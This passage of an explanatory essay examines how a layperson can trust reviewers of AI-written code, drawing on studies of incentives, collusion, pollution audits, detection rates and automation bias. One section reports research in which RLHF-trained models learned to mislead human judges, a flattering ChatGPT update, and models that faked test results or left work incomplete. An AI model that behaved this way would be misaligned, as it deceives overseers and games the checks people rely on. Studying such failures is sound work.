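A more ordinary weakness of the accountant's recommendation is that it concerns a different task. The owner trusts the accountant about tax, and the accountant trusts the engineer to build websites. Neither has any evidence about how well the engineer finds mistakes in someone else's billing code, since the accountant could see only that the website worked. A referral is much more useful from someone who hired the engineer for a similar review and had some way of noticing if it was poor. The owner can find out whether this referral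 is of that kind by asking the accountant what the engineer checked and how the accountant knew the result was right.

Chains of trust also have links that the person at the end can't see. Christianson is concerned with online systems, where Bob may rely on people Alice has never heard of, or even on someone she believes to be an attacker. If her trust in Bob automatically extended to these people, she would be exposed to them without knowing it. The clinic's engineer might similarly hand half the code to a subcontractor. If a chain has three links and each independently holds 80% of the time, the whole chain holds only about half the time.

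One remedy is to rely on people in ways that others can check. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob is authorised to issue security certificates for software, and he relies on Carol to run the required tests. The tests are public, so Alice can repeat them, or ask someone she trusts to do so, even if she has never heard of Carol. The evidence column in the clinic's scope likewise lets a second engineer rerun the twenty billing examples without trusting whoever ran them first.

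A licence is a referral from an institution, and Nguyen explains when a layperson has reason to accept one. Some fields produce results that anybody can judge. I can't assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so I have reason to trust the profession and therefore the licences it grants. Outsiders can't judge the results of other fields directly, but they can judge the results of a field that relies on them. For example, nuclear engineers depend on particle physics, and their reactors work. Nguyen calls a field with neither kind of support a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognise other experts.

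Anyone can see whether an app opens, so programming is not an island. Reviewing programs is closer to what Nguyen calls a "cognitive swamp", a field whose tests exist but are obscure and hard for outsiders to use. Nguyen's example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash. Clients seldom find out what a reviewer missed, so they can't tell whether the profession as a whole is good at finding defects. In most places, an engineer needs no licence to review software. Lawyers and accountants need licences for much of their work, but a licence to practise law is weak evidence of how well its holder checks an AI-written brief.

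Grundmann also thinks that laypeople have to start from an institution. Unless there are signs that science is not working properly, he advises them to treat members of the scientific community as experts in a minimal sense and to follow their consensus. This works only where an institution selects people for their competence at the task, and no comparable institution selects freelance reviewers of AI-written code.

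A poor choice of expert can reinforce itself. Nguyen describes people whose flawed judgment leads them to pick bad advisers, who then reinforce those flaws. For example, an owner who believes that AI agents hardly ever make mistakes may find a relaxed engineer more sensible than a worried one, and then take the relaxed engineer's clean report as confirmation of that belief.

### A label and the tutor behind it

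A label such as "independently checked" can lead people to trust a piece of work. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied such a label in a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK university. (This Nguyen is a business school researcher, not the philosopher.) In 2024/25 the lecturer for the second half of the course used NotebookLM, a Google tool that generates material from uploaded documents, to produce a ten-minute podcast, a set of frequently asked questions and a study guide with a quiz for each week's topic. The graduate teaching assistant who ran the tutorials compared these with the slides and readings, and revised the prompts or regenerated sections where the output was vague or didn't match. Students received the materials under the label "AI-generated and academically verified", with the teaching assistant's name.

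The first half of the course had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before, so Dang and Nguyen could compare how marks changed in each half. Each year had 85 students. The average exam mark rose by 0.73 out of 50 in the half with the materials and fell by 1.61 in the other, a difference of 2.34 marks. The weakest fifth of students accounted for about three-quarters of this difference. The share of students scoring below 60%, an important boundary for British degrees, fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in the half with the materials and rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in the other.

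The result at the 60% boundary held when Dang and Nguyen removed the five students with the lowest marks in that half of the course the year before, but the average effect shrank to 1.56 marks and was no longer statistically significant. Neither result shows that the checking helped, because no group received the same podcasts and quizzes unchecked. Students may also have moved revision time from one half of the course to the other.

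Interviews and feedback from 36 students give more direct evidence about the label, although they come from a research assistant's notes, not recordings. Many students were wary of AI-generated material until they saw that someone had verified it. They trusted the verifier because it was a person they knew. "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA," said one, meaning the graduate teaching assistant. Students still scrutinized the labelled material, and one reported becoming more critical because of the label. Dang and Nguyen think that students might trust a stranger's name less, but they did not test this.

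The students had seen the assistant teach, so they had good reason to trust the assistant about economics. They had much less evidence of how carefully the assistant checked podcasts, which is a different task. In this case the assistant did check them, since the first drafts were not good enough to release. The assistant estimated that producing and checking a week's materials took only about 30 minutes.

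Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can keep reassuring people after the checking behind it has become cursory. This could happen if the amount of AI material grows faster than the time available to check it, or if an update to the model changes the kinds of mistakes it makes. In the clinic example, the careful engineer would gradually become a rubber-stamper, passing 95% of unsound systems instead of 40%. An approval would lose its value, but the sign-off would look the same.

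They recommend keeping a record of what the verifier checked and when, with the time spent and the changes made for each item. The clinic owner could ask each candidate for such a record from earlier jobs. The owner doesn't need to understand code to notice that an engineer spent 40 hours on one system two years ago and six hours on a similar one last month.

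## Paying the reviewer: incentives to look and to report

An engineer who charges a flat $4,000 per review earns more than six times as much per hour by spending six hours on it instead of 40. If the engineer's reviews get shorter, the flat fee may be the reason, rather than a decline in ability.

The way an engineer is paid may give them no reason to look for the double billing, or no reason to mention it once they have found it. These problems need different remedies, because paying for longer hours doesn't help an engineer who fears losing a client by reporting a defect, and promising that nobody will resent bad news doesn't get the engineer to check the billing module.

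### When careful work pays

Suppose the clinic pays a fixed $4,000, and the engineer can either read the system carefully in 40 hours or skim it in eight. Skimming frees 32 hours, which the engineer can sell to other clients for $3,200. If the owner finds out, the engineer has to refund the fee and loses three future reviews, a total of $16,000. An engineer who cares only about money will read carefully if

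chance of discovery × loss on discovery > value of the time saved.

With these figures the chance of discovery has to be at least 20%. Plenty of engineers would do the work properly anyway, out of pride or conscience, but the owner can't tell which ones.

A 20% chance of discovery is hard to reach. If one such system in five has a serious defect, and the owner learns of skimming only when a defect surfaces, the chance reaches 20% only if every defect surfaces and every owner concludes that the engineer skimmed. If half of the defects surface in time, and half of those owners conclude that the engineer skimmed, the chance is 5%, and the loss on discovery would have to be $64,000.

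The owner could instead demand a penalty whenever a serious defect turns up, without asking how the engineer missed it. But this punishes careful engineers too. At a detection rate of 60%, a careful engineer leaves a serious defect in 8% of systems, while one who skims and finds nothing leaves one in 20%. Careful reading lowers the chance of paying the penalty by only 12 percentage points, so the penalty has to be about $26,700 to justify the $3,200 of work it takes. A careful engineer would then expect to pay about $2,100 per job in penalties, and would want a higher fee to cover it.

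Planted errors, which are known mistakes put in the work on purpose, can raise the chance of catching a reviewer who skims, but a layperson may find it easier to reduce the time that skimming saves. Suppose it takes 28 hours to produce the evidence that the clinic's scope requires, such as the test files and the record of a recovery from backup. An engineer who must hand over this evidence can skip only the other 12 hours. That saves $1,200, so the chance of discovery needed to deter skimming falls to 7.5%. A dishonest engineer could still forge the files, but a forged test log is much harder to explain away than a careless reading.

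*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people engaged more with checking AI output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more noticeable. It adds that merely telling reviewers to be careful "treats attention as a personality trait".

### Who bothers to check

Huang and colleagues also model whether a worker bothers to check at all. The worker can do a task by hand, or delegate it to an AI and choose a checking effort *s* between 0 and 1. The probability of success after delegating is

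p = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w,

where p_a is the AI's success rate, p_w is the worker's own, and φ(s) is the chance of catching an error. The worker's utility is

b × p − l × (1 − p) − cost of effort,

where b is the benefit from success and l the loss from failure. The institution that employs the worker has a utility of the same form, but with more at stake, and it counts only part of the worker's costs.

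By default, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, in arbitrary units. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, and counts 30% of the worker's costs. The AI still succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Full checking effort costs the worker 1, and doing the task by hand costs 2.5 for a worker whose efficiency is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of catching an error is now 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is again the worker's checking ability.

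A worker will check only if the first bit of effort brings more benefit than it costs. Catching an error gives the worker a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success. That change is worth 14 and redoing the task costs 2.5, so catching an error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so being certain to catch errors would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8. For a worker of ability α, the first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α and costs 1 per unit. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if 2.8 × 2α is more than 1, which requires an ability above about 0.18.

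| | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Task done by hand | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegated, checking ability 0.15 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegated, checking ability 1 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The worker with an ability of 0.15 delegates and checks nothing. The worker is better off than when doing the task by hand, but the institution loses more than a quarter of the value it had before. The worker with an ability of 1 makes 68% of the maximum effort and catches 58% of the errors, so about 80% of tasks succeed. Workers with abilities between 0.18 and roughly 0.37 check a little, but the institution still does worse than it did without AI.

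The weak checker is behaving rationally. Full effort would leave this worker 0.35 worse off, although it would raise the institution's utility by 1.2. Both could gain from a deal if the institution could observe the checking, and Huang and colleagues consider a reward for checking effort. Their illustrative reward is 0.2 for full effort and proportionally less for partial effort. With it, the weak checker starts to check but makes only about 8% of the possible effort. A reward just above 0.5 would induce full effort and leave the institution with a utility of 5.6 after paying it, compared with 4.9 without the reward. The institution would still prefer this worker to do the task by hand.

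Better AI can leave the institution worse off. For example, suppose a worker is fast, with an efficiency of 0.8, but has a checking ability of only 0.1. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, this worker prefers to do the task by hand, and the institution gets 7.2. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker switches to delegating without checking, and the institution gets 6.2.

Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 X-ray cases. The clinician agreed with experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, and took about a third less time with the help. The AI alone agreed with experts on all the findings in 14 cases. The clinician's drop with help is only two cases, so it is weak evidence of relying too much on a less accurate AI. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of how to fit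 the model, not as a test of it.

This worker delegates the task, checks it and gains when it succeeds, but the clinic's engineer gains from a sound billing system only what the contract provides. With a fixed fee and no chance of discovery, the 14 units that depend on success fall to zero, so checking is not worth the effort at any level of ability. The model also does not cover an engineer who finds an error and keeps quiet.

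### When errors become rare

The effort condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes what Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which motivating people to check an AI can cost more as it becomes more reliable.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version. A person receives answers from an AI that is wrong with probability p, and can submit them unchanged or make an effort to catch errors. In a simple case, an effort of e catches an error with probability e and costs e²/2, and the person earns R for every correct answer. Extra effort raises expected pay at a rate of Rp and raises the cost at a rate of e, so the person chooses e = Rp. To get someone to catch half of the errors, R must be 5 if the AI is wrong one time in ten, and 50 if it is wrong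 one time in a hundred. The effort costs the person only 0.125 in both cases, and most of the pay is for answers that the AI got right.

Yin and colleagues prove that any payment that rises in proportion to the number of correct answers has this problem, with a cost that grows at least as fast as 1/p. More complex schemes, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy, might slow the growth but can't stop it.

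The proof covers payments that depend only on whether the finished work is correct, so it does not apply to a bounty for each serious defect found. A careful engineer finds a serious defect in 12% of systems like the clinic's, so a bounty of about $26,700 would, on average, cover the extra $3,200 of work. If AI improved until only one system in twenty had a serious defect, the engineer would collect the bounty on 3% of jobs, and it would have to be about $107,000. The average cost would still be $3,200, but few freelancers would work 32 hours for a 3% chance of being paid, and the clinic would be promising twice what the defect could cost it.

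By then a careful review would be worth only $1,500 to the clinic, so the clinic should probably stop paying for careful reviews. The paradox matters more where a rare error would be very harmful, as in software that calculates drug doses.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. But the same people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, so blind trust in the AI can't fully explain the reduced effort.

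### Paying a reviewer to keep quiet

Now suppose a software agency used the AI agent to build the clinic's system, and the clinic will pay the agency once the engineer approves it. The engineer finds the double billing, which would cost the agency $6,000 to fix. Approving the system anyway would cost the engineer $3,200 on average, assuming a 20% chance of losing $16,000. If the agency secretly paid the engineer between $3,200 and $6,000 to approve it, both would be better off.

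Tirole (1985) built a theory of such deals in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in a journal the following year. In the theory, a principal wants work done, an agent (here a person or firm, not an AI) does it, and a supervisor observes the agent and reports to the principal. In one example, a worker makes parts that the principal can't judge directly, and a production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty.

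If the principal can see every payment, a flat wage gives the supervisor no reason to lie, and the principal can use the report to reward or punish the worker. This fails once the supervisor and the worker can exchange favours in secret. If the worker is penalised for faulty parts, the supervisor can report too few of them and the two can share what the worker saves. In the extreme case, where the principal can observe nothing else about quality, the reports are worthless and the principal does better to hire no supervisor.

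The favours are seldom cash, because cash leaves evidence. Tirole mentions workers who spare a foreman trouble and defence contractors who give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and who can claim to have hired them for their talent. In the clinic's case, the agency could recommend the engineer to its other customers. If both sides expect to meet again, nobody has to propose a deal openly, so Tirole sees a case for short relationships and outside consultants. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, apart from a sociologist's studies of French state bodies, where foremen tended to side with their workers.

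The agency can also pay the engineer not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model by letting the agent pay the supervisor in advance not to monitor. The agency might hint at future work in return for a quick review by saying that eight hours should be plenty and that it has three more systems coming up. This is probably harder to expose than a false report, since the engineer doesn't learn of the double billing and so doesn't have to lie about it.

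How much damage collusion does depends on the kind of information the reviewer reports. In the model in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000), collusion costs the principal nothing extra when the report is "hard" information, meaning roughly that others can verify it. A list of steps that reproduces a double bill is hard information, while a report of "no serious defects found" is very soft. According to *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003), even soft information can be worth paying for when the supervisor and the agent don't know everything about each other. Tirole's useless supervisor is therefore an extreme case.

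An engineer can still suppress hard evidence, so the owner might pay for it. In the example above, a reward of $2,800 for each serious defect that the owner can reproduce would leave the engineer and the agency no room for a deal. Keeping quiet would then cost the engineer $6,000 on average, which is the most the agency would pay.

The original example involves no agency. The AI agent has no favours to offer, and the owner, who pays the engineer, will bear the loss if the system is faulty. The engineer is therefore under less pressure to stay quiet, and that pressure comes mainly from the owner, who has already told patients that online booking opens on Monday.

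### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how reviewers' pay affects their reviews comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its emissions. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

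The price alone suggested that these rules weren't working. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 ($200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

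1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

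Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Some 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

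The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors signing up. Generous pay doesn't seem to explain it either. The researchers estimate that taking the measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, and the new fee was only 21,000 above the old average.

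Factories under the new rules also emitted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to shut down or disconnect. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

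The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each needs the others. Auditors would pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work. Back-checks do little if factories can still choose a lenient auditor next year, and random assignment does little if the fee won't pay for the measurements. There is some separate evidence for paying auditors by accuracy, which began in the second year. The pollution they reported under the new rules then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the same time.

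The regulator adopted much of the scheme. It approved random allocation, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also attributes the reform to the experiment.

A reviewer of AI-written code is harder to check than a pollution auditor. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers, but a second engineer has to reread much of the code and may miss the same defect. Under the old rules, factories also wanted clean reports and chose who wrote them. The clinic can avoid that conflict of interest, but its situation would be much closer to the factories' if the agency in the earlier example picked and paid the clinic's engineer. AI companies likewise often pay the outside auditors who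 examine them.

### Choosing a fee

| Arrangement | Incentive to look | Incentive to report | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | Good if the hours are real, but the engineer can bill for hours never worked | Good, since defects bring more paid work | Bills that always reach the agreed maximum, with no dated notes or test runs to match |
| Fixed fee | Poor, since every hour skipped is profit | Poor if the fee also has to cover retesting | A price too low to pay for the hours in the scope |
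| Fee due only on approval | Poor, since a defect delays payment | Very poor | A reviewer who has never failed a system |
| Bounty for each defect | Good while defects are common | Good, but it rewards exaggeration | Long lists of trivial faults |
| Hope of repeat business | Good if the client can detect skimming | Depends on who does the rehiring | Findings that get milder as the relationship goes on |

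AI complicates the choice between an hourly rate and a fixed fee. *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing* (2026) observes that the traditional consulting formula, the number of consultants times hours times an hourly rate, describes less and less of what firms charge for. Suppose the clinic's engineer uses an AI tool to finish the review in 15 hours. At an hourly rate, the engineer earns $1,500 and has a reason to hide the tool or avoid it. The engineer earns $4,000 with a fixed fee, and so has a reason to use the tool even if it finds less than a careful reading would.

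An owner who knows nothing about code can still check whether a fixed fee covers the work by dividing it by an hourly rate. At $100 an hour, a bid of $1,500 for the clinic's 40-hour scope pays for 15 hours. The engineer may be unusually fast or short of clients, but a low bid can also mean that some of the work won't be done. Gujarat's auditors were selling reports for less than the measurements cost, and anyone who knew both prices could have guessed that the auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

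People can easily agree to a fee that depends on approval without meaning to. An owner might hold back the last $2,000 "until the system goes live" to keep the engineer motivated, but then any defect that delays the launch also delays the engineer's payment.

An engineer who wants repeat business from clinic owners has a reason to catch double bills, because missing one could lose that business. But if the repeat business would come from the agency, the engineer risks losing it by finding a double bill. Gujarat's auditors were in this second position, where a reputation for leniency attracts customers.

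Under a reasonable contract, the clinic would pay the $4,000 when the engineer delivers the evidence listed in the scope, whatever the verdict, and would pay separately for any retesting after repairs. The engineer then loses nothing by reporting a defect. The incentive to look is still too weak, because even with the evidence requirement, the chance of being caught skimming has to reach 7.5% to deter it. The owner could say in advance that a second engineer will reread everything if a ten-sided die lands on one. If a rereading always exposes skimming, this raises the chance of being caught to at least 10%, at an average cost of $400.

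Making random checks less often saves money, but someone who expects few checks may decide to take the risk, as *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) notes when discussing possible extensions to its model. If the clinic used a twenty-sided die to decide when to check, its engineer would be better off skimming.

### Reviewers whom nobody pays

Many open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and propose changes to, depend on volunteer maintainers to review those changes. These maintainers aren't paid for their reviews, whatever they find. AI has made it much easier to send them material to review. If each proposed change takes an hour to check, maintainers spend an average of two hours per useful change when half are worth accepting, and ten hours when only one in ten is.

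Volunteer reviewers have less reason than a hired engineer to approve work they haven't read, because they have no client to please and many use the software themselves. They can also openly decline to review, unlike a freelancer who has accepted a fee. When volunteers lack an incentive to review, the signs are therefore likely to be public: a growing queue, changes that nobody reviews, or large changes accepted within minutes.

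Rahman and colleagues bring together several studies of this strain. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. In a study of 294 projects, Afroz and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for changes from one-time contributors was 18% lower than they estimated it would otherwise have been. The changes may have got worse, or maintainers may have lost patience with strangers, which would be hard on newcomers who had done careful work.

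Some projects now try to shift the work back to whoever submits the change. Hora and Robbes, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required a human to be involved. A contributor who has to explain and test each change before submitting it can't send fifty in an afternoon. But an AI agent can write an explanation in seconds, and a maintainer can't easily tell whether a person wrote it.

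The volume of code produced is a poor measure of whether review works. Practitioners describe systems that produce large amounts of code and still require human approval, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that such figures don't show how closely anyone read the code or whether the human ever changed a verdict. A company that builds its product on a volunteer project can check whether verdicts changed, because the project's rejected changes are usually public.

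## How reviewers read AI-written work, and what they miss

Suppose the clinic's engineer is competent, has a written scope, gets the same fee whatever the verdict and wants to do the job properly. The engineer may still miss the double billing. The figures for the clinic are based on the assumption that the engineer finds 60% of serious defects. If one system in five has such a defect, the engineer must find at least 40% of them for the review to be worth its $4,000 cost.

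### How much competent readers miss

Medical journals have tested how well their peer reviewers spot weaknesses in a paper. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review mentioned two of the eight on average. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or requiring reviewers to sign their reports, made little difference to how well they did.

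Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger trial in 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They put nine major and five minor errors into each paper and sent up to three papers to each of 607 reviewers for the same journal. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. Some then received training, which helped only slightly. The average was 2.71 for the second paper and 3.0 for the third. Reviewers most often caught a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting the paper noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

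At a detection rate of 29%, the clinic's review would be worth about $2,900, which is less than it costs. The engineer has some advantages over a peer reviewer, including 40 paid hours, a list of what to check and the ability to run the system. The trials may also understate what the reviewers noticed, because someone who has found three fatal flaws in a paper has little reason to list a fourth. But the reviewers who would have accepted the paper had no such reason to stop, and they reported fewer errors than the rest.

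These papers were full of errors, so rarity can't explain why the reviewers missed them. Serious errors may be rare in AI-written work, which would add a separate difficulty.

### Rare errors and long days

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner described this difficulty in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

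The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low "quitting threshold". Many of the misses happen because the searcher never looks at the target. Part of the effect may be less worrying because, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people sometimes get into the habit of answering "absent" and press the key too fast. An engineer who writes a report over several days has time to correct that sort of slip.

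Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in the clinic, as WBUR (2011) reported when the results first came out. Wolfe warned against treating the 30% as the hospital's ordinary miss rate, because the important result was the difference between the two figures.

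The rarity of each kind of error also matters. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Code review is probably more like this game than like mammography. The clinic's engineer will find something to mention in almost every file, such as a confusing name or a missing error message. But the engineer may never have come across a defect like billing again for a moved appointment.

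*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. None of these experiments involved code, and following a program's logic is different from scanning a picture, so any figure for the engineer is a guess. If rarity lowered the engineer's detection rate in the same proportion as the radiologists' (from 88% to 70%), the engineer's would fall from 60% to about 48%. A careful review that was worth $1,500 when one system in twenty had a serious defect would then be worth about $1,200.

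The owner is still better off when errors are rare. In Wolfe's experiment, the volunteers missed about 3.5 tools per hundred images when half of the images contained one, and only 0.3 when one in a hundred did. As AI improves, the clinic gets safer even if its reviewers get worse at finding the remaining errors, but each review contributes less to that safety.

Researchers have found the effect hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one remedy, short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, helped them find more rare targets. It also produced more false alarms. Managers use a similar idea when they plant known errors in the work a reviewer checks.

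Tiredness reduces accuracy only slightly, at least over a single day. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (2010), Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues had 40 radiologists look for fractures before and after a day's work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

### Plausible code without a reason

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, report further results from the survey of 239 practitioners, which asked the same people matching questions about human-written and AI-written code changes. In response to an open question, 158 said AI-written changes were harder to approve and explained why. Of these, 40.5% said the code ignored the rest of the project or the rules of the business, which was the most common reason. About 30% mentioned unclear intentions, 29% code that looks right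 but is wrong, and 27% the amount of code. In addition, 16% did not trust the tests or explanations that came with the code.

Without knowing the intention behind code, a reviewer can mistake a bug for a design decision. Suppose the engineer sees that the clinic's system creates a new invoice whenever an appointment's time changes. With no human author to ask, the engineer has to infer a reason from the code, and might conclude that every appointment slot has its own invoice to keep the records simple. That reason fits the code because the engineer derived it from the code, and it makes the double billing look deliberate. The survey suggests that reviewers do lose the author as a source of information. When human-written logic isn't obvious, 71% ask the author for clarification, but only 50% ask the person who prompted the AI about unclear AI-written logic.

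An explanation from the AI doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose the better of two proposed fixes for each of four real security flaws. Apart from correctness, participants favoured fixes that made clear how they removed the flaw, kept the program's other functions intact and looked easy to install. These are sensible preferences, but an AI model can explain a wrong fix as clearly as a right one, so a reviewer who treats clarity as a sign of correctness will sometimes approve a wrong fix. The experiment did not measure how often this happens, since every fix had already passed the relevant tests.

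Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a suggested revision, which was correct for some participants and wrong for others. Those who saw more complex code accepted wrong revisions more often. The researchers had expected this because they thought people who struggle to understand something are more inclined to take a ready-made answer. An AI agent's change to a billing system gives the reviewer a ready-made answer when working one out independently might take an afternoon.

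### Output trained to win approval

Some AI output is persuasive because of how developers trained the model. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what was rated highly. If the raters can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, the model can improve its ratings by becoming more convincing.

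In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people judge answers a model gave before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, with three to ten minutes for each answer. The training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. It raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on questions about long stories and by 18.3% on programming problems. Some of the wrong programs were harder to read and passed the tests that the judges wrote for them. The models were small by today's standards and the judges had little time, so the figures don't carry over to an engineer with 40 hours and a 2026 model.

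The problem later appeared in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said one contributing change was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By then developers were also training models on code and mathematics with automatic tests, whose results a persuasive explanation can't affect. The tests then became the weak point. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites cases in which models left work incomplete or faked test results. The engineer now has as much reason to doubt passing tests written by the agent as to doubt a confident paragraph.

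### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers may also accept an answer because a machine gave it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to assume that machine-generated solutions are correct and to attend too little to contrary information.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced.

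Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, although all of them had taken 20 hours of training in using AI.

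Recchia and colleagues studied people who had plenty of time to check. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to spend several weeks answering 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own estimate, saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, researched the question online and then gave a final estimate. Half also received suggestions from the model about what to look up. After the research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. The suggestions gave no overall advantage.

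These participants were laypeople, so they resemble the clinic owner more than the engineer. But the engineer is also a layperson when the code deals with insurance rules or medical records. A person who looks up whether a moved appointment is billable, after reading code that bills for it, will find some clinic that charges for late changes.

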